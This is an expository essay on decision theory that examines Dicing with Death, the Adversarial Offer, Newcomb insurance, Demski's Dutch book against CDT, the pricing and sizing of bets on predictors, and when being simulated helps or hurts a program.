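Ahmed's 2014 case "Dicing with Death" adds a merchant to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin to decide which city you go to. Death can predict whether you will accept this offer, but not how the coin will land.

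Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee d, and let D be your credence that Death is waiting in Damascus. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth 10D, staying in Damascus 10(1 − D) and paying for the coin 5 − d. The values for the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, which is better than the coin. CDT therefore never recommends paying, however small the fee. Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong, because people who choose a city themselves nearly always die, while half of those who pay for the coin survive.

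EDT recommends the coin. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) reaches this result with a short program that models a similar case without a merchant's fee. In the program, a third of people always flee, a third always stay and a third toss a coin. Death knows which kind of person he faces, and tosses his own coin against the third kind.

Lu defends refusing to pay. If deliberation leaves you exactly undecided between the cities, your choice is already as random as the merchant's coin, and if not, you could toss a coin of your own. Lu doubts that Death could predict how your indecision will end. Records of your past behaviour wouldn't cover such an unusual encounter, and a simulation of your reasoning would reach the same indecision. The simulation argument fails for a deterministic program, because a copy of the program also runs the tie-break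 and so makes the same choice.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of the shots he faces. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves the kicker with a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches for cues as the kicker shoots, so the kicker should use the gadget, because it makes those cues useless. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then scar the kicker without helping, and that Ahmed's case is of this second kind.

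This judgement is hard to accept if the goalkeeper's record is genuine. About one in 100 kickers who choose a side themselves will score, compared with about 50 in 100 who use the gadget. Lu is right that the gadget can't change which side the goalkeeper has picked. But causalists reason the same way in Newcomb's problem, so this point won't persuade anyone who thinks Ahmed's case counts against that reasoning.

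Schwarz replies to Ahmed in a blog post with the same title, *Dicing with death*. He argues that the result depends on whether Death can predict the coin and whether he can predict how an undecided agent's tie-break will turn out:

| What Death can predict | CDT's average score | EDT's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
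| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two cases, and EDT only in the third. But the third is the one that applies to a deterministic program with access to a physical coin, if the predictor has the program's code.

In that case, Schwarz thinks CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided. An undecided agent whose tie-break Death can predict is sure to die, so each definite option looks better than remaining undecided. But none of the definite options is stable either. An agent that is sure it will stay in Damascus would rather go to Aleppo, and vice versa. An agent that is sure it will pay for the coin thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so it would rather go straight to Aleppo and save the fee.

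To make this seem less strange, he supposes that the agent must give up both arms to use the coin. An agent who is sure it will do so can see that going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival without the injury. Schwarz suggests that using the coin seems rational only because we assume that some option must be. He considers saying that decision theory gives no answer here, or adding a rule for choosing among unstable options. If the rule ranked each option by its expected value once the agent had settled on it, tossing the coin would come first. Under this rule, the buyer should also decline the Adversarial Offer, since declining is worth $0 and buying is worth −$0.25. But the rule would also favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so a causalist would have to limit it to cases without a stable option.

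### Choosing a policy in advance

Another defence addresses the version of the offer in which a CDT buyer pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe *policy-CDT*, under which an agent follows the plan it would have committed to before its first decision, even if it had no way to commit. On Monday, the buyer compares four plans: pay the fee, buy box 1, buy box 2 or buy nothing. Buying nothing is $0.20 better than paying the fee, whatever is in the boxes, so the buyer doesn't pay.

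But policy-CDT still recommends buying a box. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so no plan chosen on Monday can affect it, and at least one box looks worth $0.50 or more. The buyer therefore avoids a sure loss of $0.20 but loses $0.25 on average. Without the opt-out, the buyer makes only one decision, so policy-CDT and ordinary CDT agree.

Policy-CDT also makes an agent's choice depend on irrelevant earlier decisions. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Policy-CDT recommends taking one box, because a commitment to one-boxing made on Thursday would have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, the agent's first decision would have come after the scan, and policy-CDT would have recommended taking both boxes.

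A trivial decision, such as one about a peppermint, would even have saved the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. If the buyer had made one on Saturday, before the seller's prediction, it would have committed to buying nothing. FDT doesn't depend on when such a decision comes.

It is also unclear whose plans should count. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision, and the couple share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory. If both use ordinary CDT, she pays the $0.20. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't know what policy-CDT should recommend to her.

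### Preparing for the worst case

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could also consider several probability distributions instead of settling on a single credence, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Suppose that in one distribution box 1 is full with probability 25% and box 2 with probability 75%, and that a second distribution reverses these figures. In the worst case, buying either box is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Declining is worth $0 under both distributions, so the buyer declines. It also has no reason to pay on Monday, because it expects to decline on Tuesday.

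The same buyer still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it considers every probability from 1% to 99% that the million is in the opaque box. In the worst case, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every probability. This makes the rule attractive to causalists, who can keep the dominance argument and still decline the seller's boxes.

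The rule also gives the buyer a reason to use an unpredictable coin. In the example above, buying each box with probability 1/2 is worth $0.50 under both distributions, which is better than declining. In Ahmed's case, suppose an agent considers probabilities from 25% to 75% that Death is in Damascus. Either city is then worth 2.5 to the agent in the worst case, so it will pay any fee below 2.5 for the coin.

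With a $3 prize and a $1 price, the buyer declines both boxes only if its range of distributions includes, for each box, one that gives that box at most a one-in-three chance of being full. If it considered only probabilities between 40% and 60% for each box being full, either box would offer an expected profit of at least 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20, and it would buy one. The rule doesn't determine which distributions to include.

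A wide range makes the buyer turn down good bets when nobody is predicting it. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio. One $1 ticket pays $3 if a randomly drawn ball is red, and another pays $3 if it is black. A buyer that thinks the share of red balls could be anywhere from 25% to 75% will refuse each ticket if it evaluates them separately, although buying both would guarantee a $1 profit. Many theorists hold that a rational agent should always accept one of two complementary bets like these. The philosopher Seamus Bradley rejects this requirement for agents with imprecise probabilities, and argues that dropping it protects them from Dutch books, though not the kind that Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed.

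The worst-case rule also fails to protect the agent in Gallow's swapping game, where paying $60 to swap boxes is $40 better than not swapping under either prediction. Swapping therefore has the better worst case, so an agent following the rule swaps and still loses $60 against a perfect predictor. To avoid this loss, an agent must treat its own choice as relevant to the prediction, which none of these causal rules tells it to do.

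| Defence | What it requires of the agent | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable coin | A physical source of randomness and a willingness to use it | The seller can empty the boxes if she predicts or observes a coin toss |
| Ratifiability | The ability to randomise without the seller's anticipating it | Otherwise no option passes the test |
| Deliberation until credences settle | A tie-break that the seller can't foresee | A deterministic program has a predictable tie-break |
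| Policy-CDT | Following a plan it would have committed to earlier | It still buys a box, and trivial earlier decisions can change what it does |
| Worst-case rule | A wide enough range of probability distributions | It turns down good pairs of bets and still loses in Gallow's game |

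## Choosing which bets to accept

A predictable program can receive offers to bet on what it will do, or on whether a prediction about it is right. To price the first kind of bet in the usual way, it must assign a credence to choosing each of its options. Some philosophers deny that an agent can use such credences while it is still choosing.

### Betting odds on one's own act

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the thesis in his title. He argues as follows:

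1. An agent prefers act A to act B but hasn't chosen yet. Someone offers it a ticket that pays $10 if it takes A.
2. The agent can now combine either act with buying or refusing the ticket.
3. At any price up to $10, buying the ticket and taking A leaves the agent no worse off than taking A alone. It should therefore pay up to $10.
4. If the price measures the agent's credence, the agent is certain that it will take A.
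5. B is then no longer a real possibility for the agent, so a rule of choice has nothing left to rule out.

Levi avoids this result by refusing to give the agent credences in its current options. He calls such credences useless for deliberation, not incoherent.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, rejects step 3. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but won't accelerate if unsure about swerving. Likewise, an agent may be willing to take A and buy the ticket, but unwilling to pay $10 for the ticket considered on its own. Levi answers that an agent in control of both choices has no such doubt, and that an agent who considers the ticket on its own isn't deliberating about A. Levi seems right about the combined price, but this shows only that the price is a bad measure of belief. The philosopher James Joyce makes a similar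 criticism of Levi. He adds that CDT doesn't require beliefs about one's own act and that these beliefs don't justify the act, though he thinks any plausible account of human agency needs them.

Wolfgang Spohn has a different argument, which Rabinowicz illustrates with numbers. Suppose an agent slightly prefers B to A, but would switch to A for a net gain of more than 4. A ticket on A that costs 10 and pays 15 offers a gain of 5, so the agent buys it and takes A. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but offers a gain of only 2, so the agent refuses it. No single set of odds describes the agent's willingness to bet, because the offer changes the probability of the act. Rabinowicz points out that this is equally true of bets on future acts, but few people would conclude from it that we can't predict what we will do next week.

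He considers one solution, a bet that the agent forgets as soon as it accepts it. A defender of the thesis can object that an agent who bets and acts at the same moment has no time to forget. A programmer can avoid this problem by writing one module that buys tickets and another that chooses, and never passing the tickets to the second. The prices the first module pays then reflect the probabilities it assigns to the second module's choices.

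Eriksson and Rabinowicz generalise the point in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*. A person's credence in a statement can differ from their credence that it would be true if they bet on it, and their betting odds reflect the second credence.

Alan Hájek attacks Levi's thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), where he answers arguments from agency, betting and decision theory and proposes several uses for credences in one's own options. According to Vavova, he concludes that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and has only bad arguments behind it. Liu and Price defend the thesis as a case of "transparency", the idea that people answer some questions about their own minds by looking at the subject matter instead of at themselves. On this view, someone who is asked what they will do answers by deciding. But in an example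 from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer can predict the walk without having decided to take it.

The thesis would have large consequences for Newcomb's problem. Levi takes the problem to give the probability of each choice given the prediction. To work out the probability of each prediction given the choice, an agent would also need to know how likely each prediction was, and the two together imply a credence in each option. He concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. But as Rabinowicz notes, an agent can have probabilities given its acts without having probabilities for the acts, so Levi's conclusion doesn't follow if the agent learns the probability of each prediction given the choice directly. An agent who knows the predictor's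 accuracy in both directions, however, is committed to a credence in each option. If a predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and 90% of its one-boxing forecasts come true, an agent who applies these figures to itself must give one-boxing a credence of 50%.

### Newcomb insurance

Bets on the prediction raise a different problem, because the agent doesn't know what the prediction was. Ahmed's Newcomb insurance, which Neal analyses at length, adds such a bet to a small version of Newcomb's problem. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the visible box is empty. Before anyone opens the opaque box, the player, who has known about the bet from the start, must also bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

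| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The second and third plans pay the same whatever the prediction was, which explains the word "insurance".

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time, whichever choice the player makes. Once the player has chosen, betting "right" is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5, and CDT and EDT both recommend it. EDT's best overall plan is to take one box and bet "right", which is worth 0.8 × $125 − 0.2 × $75 = $85.

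If CDT compares complete plans, it rejects both plans that bet "right", although it will recommend that bet when the time comes. Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one box and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". Ahmed used the case to answer the complaint that one-boxers could have done better, since a CDT player who chooses how many boxes to take and then bets "right" could also have done better, by $50.

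A player who follows CDT can't settle on either of the remaining plans, which both involve betting "wrong". Taking both boxes is better if the predictor probably expected one-boxing, and taking one box is better otherwise. A player who leans towards taking both boxes becomes more confident that the predictor expected this, and so starts to favour taking one. That makes a one-boxing forecast seem more likely, so the player favours taking both again.

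A CDT player can avoid this by taking the later bet on "right" as given when choosing a box. Someone who starts more than 50% confident of a one-boxing forecast then takes one box, which raises their confidence. Someone who starts below 50% takes both. The choice is stable, but the payoff depends on the player's initial confidence. At 80% accuracy, starting above 50% leads to an average of $85, and starting below 50% leads to a certain $25.

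Neal argues that no predictor could run this game by ordinary means. In his example, a display shows "1" or "2", a button switches between them, and a hidden timer eventually makes the current number final. A CDT player who compares complete plans presses the button whenever the other number looks better, but each press changes which number looks better. The player's credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing hovers around 50%, where the two plans are equally good. The final choice is effectively random because it depends on exactly when the timer runs out.

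If the predictor can't foresee the timing, its forecast is independent of the choice. If each forecast has a 50% chance, the predictor is then right half the time, but the game requires accuracy above 75%. Putting $40 in the visible box moves the balancing point to 30%, which allows at most 70% accuracy. Any sum below $50 leaves the accuracy below 75%, and larger sums change which plans beat which.

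To do better, the predictor would have to predict every press of the button, including those that depend on an uncomfortable chair or a passing thought about dinner. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of the player could do this, and that forbidding players to randomise amounts to forbidding them to use CDT.

His argument is persuasive for people who deliberate this way, but it fails for a deterministic program, because a predictor can run a copy and see the final number. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the similar claim that an agent must be unpredictable to follow CDT. That claim would imply that no deterministic program with known code can follow CDT, which they find unsatisfactory.

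If the predictor does run a copy of the program, Neal finds that CDT can recommend the same plan as EDT. As in his argument for one-boxing, the program may be the copy, which wants the original to earn money. Suppose the program is equally likely to be the original or the copy, and expects its other run to take one box and bet "right". Doing the same earns $125, while the three alternatives average $100, $50 and −$25. This is the only plan that still looks best when the program expects both runs to follow it.

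In a related case from Ahmed, CDT can recommend a certain loss. As Schwarz describes it, the player chooses whether to press a button and is then offered a bet, which Ahmed assumes the player will accept. Pressing guarantees an overall loss of $0.50. Not pressing gains $0.50 if the predictor expected no press and loses $1.50 otherwise. CDT recommends pressing if the player's credence that the predictor expected no press is below one half. If the predictor is reliable, a player who is confident of pressing will have a credence below one half, and so will press. A player who is confident of not pressing also has no reason to change, and usually gains $0.50. CDT therefore permits either outcome, depending on what the player initially expects to do.

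### Demski's Dutch book

Abram Demski constructed a Dutch book that needs no second prediction. He first sketched it in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and later replaced it with a stronger version. It applies to an agent whose causal and conditional expectations for some act differ. The bookmaker sells the agent a contract before the choice and buys it back during the choice, when the agent values it differently.

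In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose a CDT program gives itself a 10% chance of taking one box, and the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever option the program takes. The program's credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. CDT therefore values one-boxing at $180,000, while the expected payoff given one-boxing is $900,000. A contract with a bookmaker is void if the program takes both boxes. If it takes one box, the bookmaker pays $820 if the box is full, and the program pays $180 if it is empty.

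1. Before the choice, the program treats its act like any other uncertain event. The contract is worth 0.1 × (0.9 × $820 − 0.1 × $180) = $72, so the program gladly buys it for $2.
2. While the program is choosing, the bookmaker offers $1 to take the contract back.
3. For one-boxing, CDT now values the contract at 0.18 × $820 − 0.82 × $180 = $0, so selling is $1 better. For two-boxing the contract is void, so selling is again $1 better.
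4. The program sells whichever option it takes, and has lost $1.

The bookmaker uses only information that the program also has. The program receives no information between the two offers that could justify the change, since it would sell in either case.

The argument has three main assumptions. The program must give the act a positive probability just before choosing, because a program that is certain of taking both boxes would pay nothing for the contract. The contract must leave the probabilities of the acts unchanged, which is more plausible if its payoffs are small. And the program must use conditional expectations for bets placed before the choice, but causal expectations for bets that are part of the choice.

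One critic objected to the first assumption by supposing that the positive probability comes only from occasional random errors. The program intends to take both boxes, sells the contract whenever it succeeds, and keeps the contract when an error makes it take only one. The sale is then not a sure loss, because the program still holds the contract in the cases that gave the contract its value. Demski replies that CDT is supposed to apply to all agents, including those who don't follow it perfectly, and that under CDT these agents should sell in every case. He adds that a program with limited computing time often doesn't know what it will output. Both replies have some merit, but neither helps the bookmaker against a program that has already proved what it will do.

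Demski concludes that the expectations any theory gets by supposing an act should match the expectations conditional on that act, at least for acts with positive probability. He doesn't conclude that EDT is right. His argument also challenges FDT. When a predictor looks only at the author's name, FDT treats the forecast as independent of the choice even if the two correlate, so its expectations differ from the conditional ones in the same way as CDT's.

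### Measuring accuracy with the bet on the table

These calculations take the predictor's accuracy as given, but offering the program a bet can change that accuracy, because the bet is part of the program's input. A program may always take one box when there is no bet, but take both when offered a bet that pays if it does. A predictor that had tested the program only without a bet would have seen it take one box every time, and would wrongly predict the same when the bet was offered.

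John takes a cab to work, and his predictor was right about every working day. Suppose someone now offers him a bet on staying at home at base-rate odds, where a winning $1 bet returns $2.99. With a $1 stake, he would gain $1.99 by ignoring the cab, so he will probably go to work. With a $100 stake, he would gain $199. If that is more than his day's pay, he places the bet and stays in bed. The predictor's record comes from mornings when John had no reason to do this, so it doesn't apply here. The predictor's accuracy may therefore depend on the stake, even when the odds stay the same.

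A predictor that knows about the bet can forecast "home" because of it. Neal makes this point against Ahmed, who wrote that the predictor in Newcomb insurance "neither knows nor cares" about the second stage. A predictor that relies on past players must use players who expected the bet, and one that runs a copy of the player must tell the copy about the bet. If the measured accuracy is then too low to make the bet attractive, the predictor can change the payoffs and collect new data, but the new payoffs may change the players' choices again. Neal notes that this process might produce a predictor that does no better than chance.

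To test a program, the tester fixes the terms of the bet, including the stake, puts them in the input, and only then records forecasts and outputs. If the stake changes, the tester has to repeat the test. A bet that isn't in the program's input doesn't affect its output, so two outsiders can bet on the program using its record from ordinary runs.

### Pricing a bet

An agent should value a bet using the probability of winning given the option it takes. Suppose a $1 bet returns x dollars, including the stake, if the prediction is right. An agent who takes option i wins with probability rᵢ, the conditional accuracy for that option. The bet is therefore profitable on average if rᵢx is above 1. A bet on the same terms that the prediction is wrong is profitable on average if (1 − rᵢ)x is above 1.

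| Accuracy given the act | A bet on "right" must return more than | A bet on "wrong" must return more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.67 | $2.50 |
| 75% | $1.33 | $4.00 |
| 90% | $1.11 | $10.00 |
| 99% | $1.01 | $100.00 |

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for accuracy among players who make the same choice as the bettor. Suppose 90% of players take one box, and a predictor is right about 95% of one-boxers but only 60% of two-boxers. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, and at that rate a $1 bet that the predictor is right, which returns $1.50 if it wins, would return about $1.37 on average. A two-boxer should refuse the bet, because for two-boxers it returns only 0.6 × $1.50 = $0.90 on average.

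At equal odds, an agent facing a good predictor should therefore favour bets that pay when the prediction is right. It should refuse bets that pay only when the prediction is wrong, unless the payout is large enough to offset the low chance of winning. The boxes in the Adversarial Offer are such bets. At 75% accuracy, each box would need to return more than $4 per dollar for the buyer to expect a profit, but the seller offers $3.

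If the bet comes after the choice, the act is a known fact, and CDT, EDT and FDT all follow this rule by using the accuracy given that act. Before the choice, CDT also treats the act as an ordinary uncertain event, provided that the bet won't influence it. The theories differ on bets that are part of the choice itself, such as buying a box from the seller. EDT still applies the rule to these bets, FDT applies it if the accuracy comes from a model of the program's procedure, and CDT does not apply it.

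The rule maximises average winnings, but an agent may also want to avoid losses. In Newcomb insurance at 80% accuracy, taking one box and betting "right" averages $85 but loses $75 one time in five. Taking one box and betting "wrong" always wins $75. An agent that can't afford a loss could reasonably give up $10 on average to avoid the risk.

An agent with little data should replace the estimated chance of winning with a cautious lower bound. After n correct predictions out of n, the lowest accuracy that would produce such a record at least 5% of the time is 0.05^(1/n). This is 55% for five predictions and 74% for ten. An agent relying on a perfect record therefore needs at least five independent predictions about the act in question before accepting an even-money bet on "right". If the predictor was right 60 times out of 100, the bound is about 0.6 − 1.645 × √(0.24/100) = 52%. A bet on "wrong"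 needs an equally cautious lower bound on the error rate. All the theories can accept this rule because it doesn't depend on how acts relate to predictions.

The offer itself may also be evidence against accepting a bet. Rabinowicz mentions the natural suspicion that a person who offers a bet knows a reason not to take it. A stranger who has read the program's code and bets at generous odds that its predictor is wrong may have found an input on which the predictor fails.

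### How much to stake

An agent who can repeat a favourable bet also has to decide how much to stake each time. Staking everything maximises average winnings, but a single loss ends the series. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the long-run growth rate of the bankroll instead. Suppose an even-money bet wins with probability p, and the agent stakes a fraction f of its bankroll. The average growth in the logarithm of the bankroll is

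p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and so

f = 2p − 1.

If the predictor is right 60% of the time given the agent's act (p = 0.6), the agent stakes 20% of its bankroll on "right", and the bankroll grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. If p is one half or less, the agent stakes nothing. The formula applies to a series of separate bets under any of the theories, as long as they give the same p.

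Overestimating p leads to staking too much, which reduces growth. If the true accuracy is 55%, the correct stake is 10%, and staking 20% produces essentially no growth. Staking 40% on a predictor that is right 60% of the time makes the bankroll shrink slowly, although every bet is favourable. Using the 52% lower bound from 100 predictions reduces the stake to about 4%.

Kelly's formula also assumes that successive results are independent, which isn't true of bets on programs that share most of their code or of repeated bets on one deterministic program. It also assumes that p doesn't depend on the size of the stake. If a bettor calculates a stake from John's ordinary record and then offers him a share of the winnings for staying at home, the offer changes p. A single bet has no long run, so Kelly's stake is right for it only if the agent values money by its logarithm.

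### When being readable helps

So far, the code-reader has mostly been someone to guard against, but being simulated can also help an agent. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which one player can pay to simulate another before acting. They proved that this can make both players better off when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who may be simulated. They also showed that it makes both worse off in some other games.

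Trust can benefit both sides of an investment. Suppose a client can hand $100 to a program. An honest program turns it into $200, returns $150 and keeps $50 for its author, so each side gains $50. A dishonest program keeps the $100. If the client can't read the code, the author earns more from a dishonest program whenever the client invests. So the client doesn't invest, and both earn nothing.

Now suppose the client can run a copy of the program for $5 and invest only if the copy is honest. An honest program earns its author $50 whether or not the client checks. A dishonest one earns $100 if the client invests without checking and nothing if the client checks, so authors do equally well either way if clients check half the time. Checking saves the client $100 whenever the program is dishonest, so the expected saving equals the $5 cost when exactly 5% of programs are dishonest. In equilibrium,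 clients check half the time and 95% of programs are honest. Authors earn $50 on average, and clients earn 0.95 × $50 − $5 = $42.50.

The author benefits only if the program returns the money once it has it. By then, keeping the money pays $50 more, and returning it is no evidence about whether the client has invested. A CDT or EDT program that knows it isn't the copy therefore keeps the money. A client who simulates such a program on the same input will see this and not invest. FDT recommends returning the money, as it recommends paying in Parfit's hitchhiker. Any author who expects enough clients to check has a reason to write code that returns the money.

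Simulation hurts both sides in a venture that requires secrecy. Suppose a program can join a client in a project that pays each of them $10. If it joins, it must also pick heads or tails while the client guesses which, and the loser pays the winner $30. Without simulation the side bet is fair, so the program joins and both average $10. If the client can simulate the program's pick for $1, the program risks joining a client who is sure to win the bet. In equilibrium, the client simulates a third of the time and the program joins only one time in 30. The program then averages nothing and the client about 33 cents. Both would average $10 again if the program picked by flipping a physical coin, which the client could not simulate.
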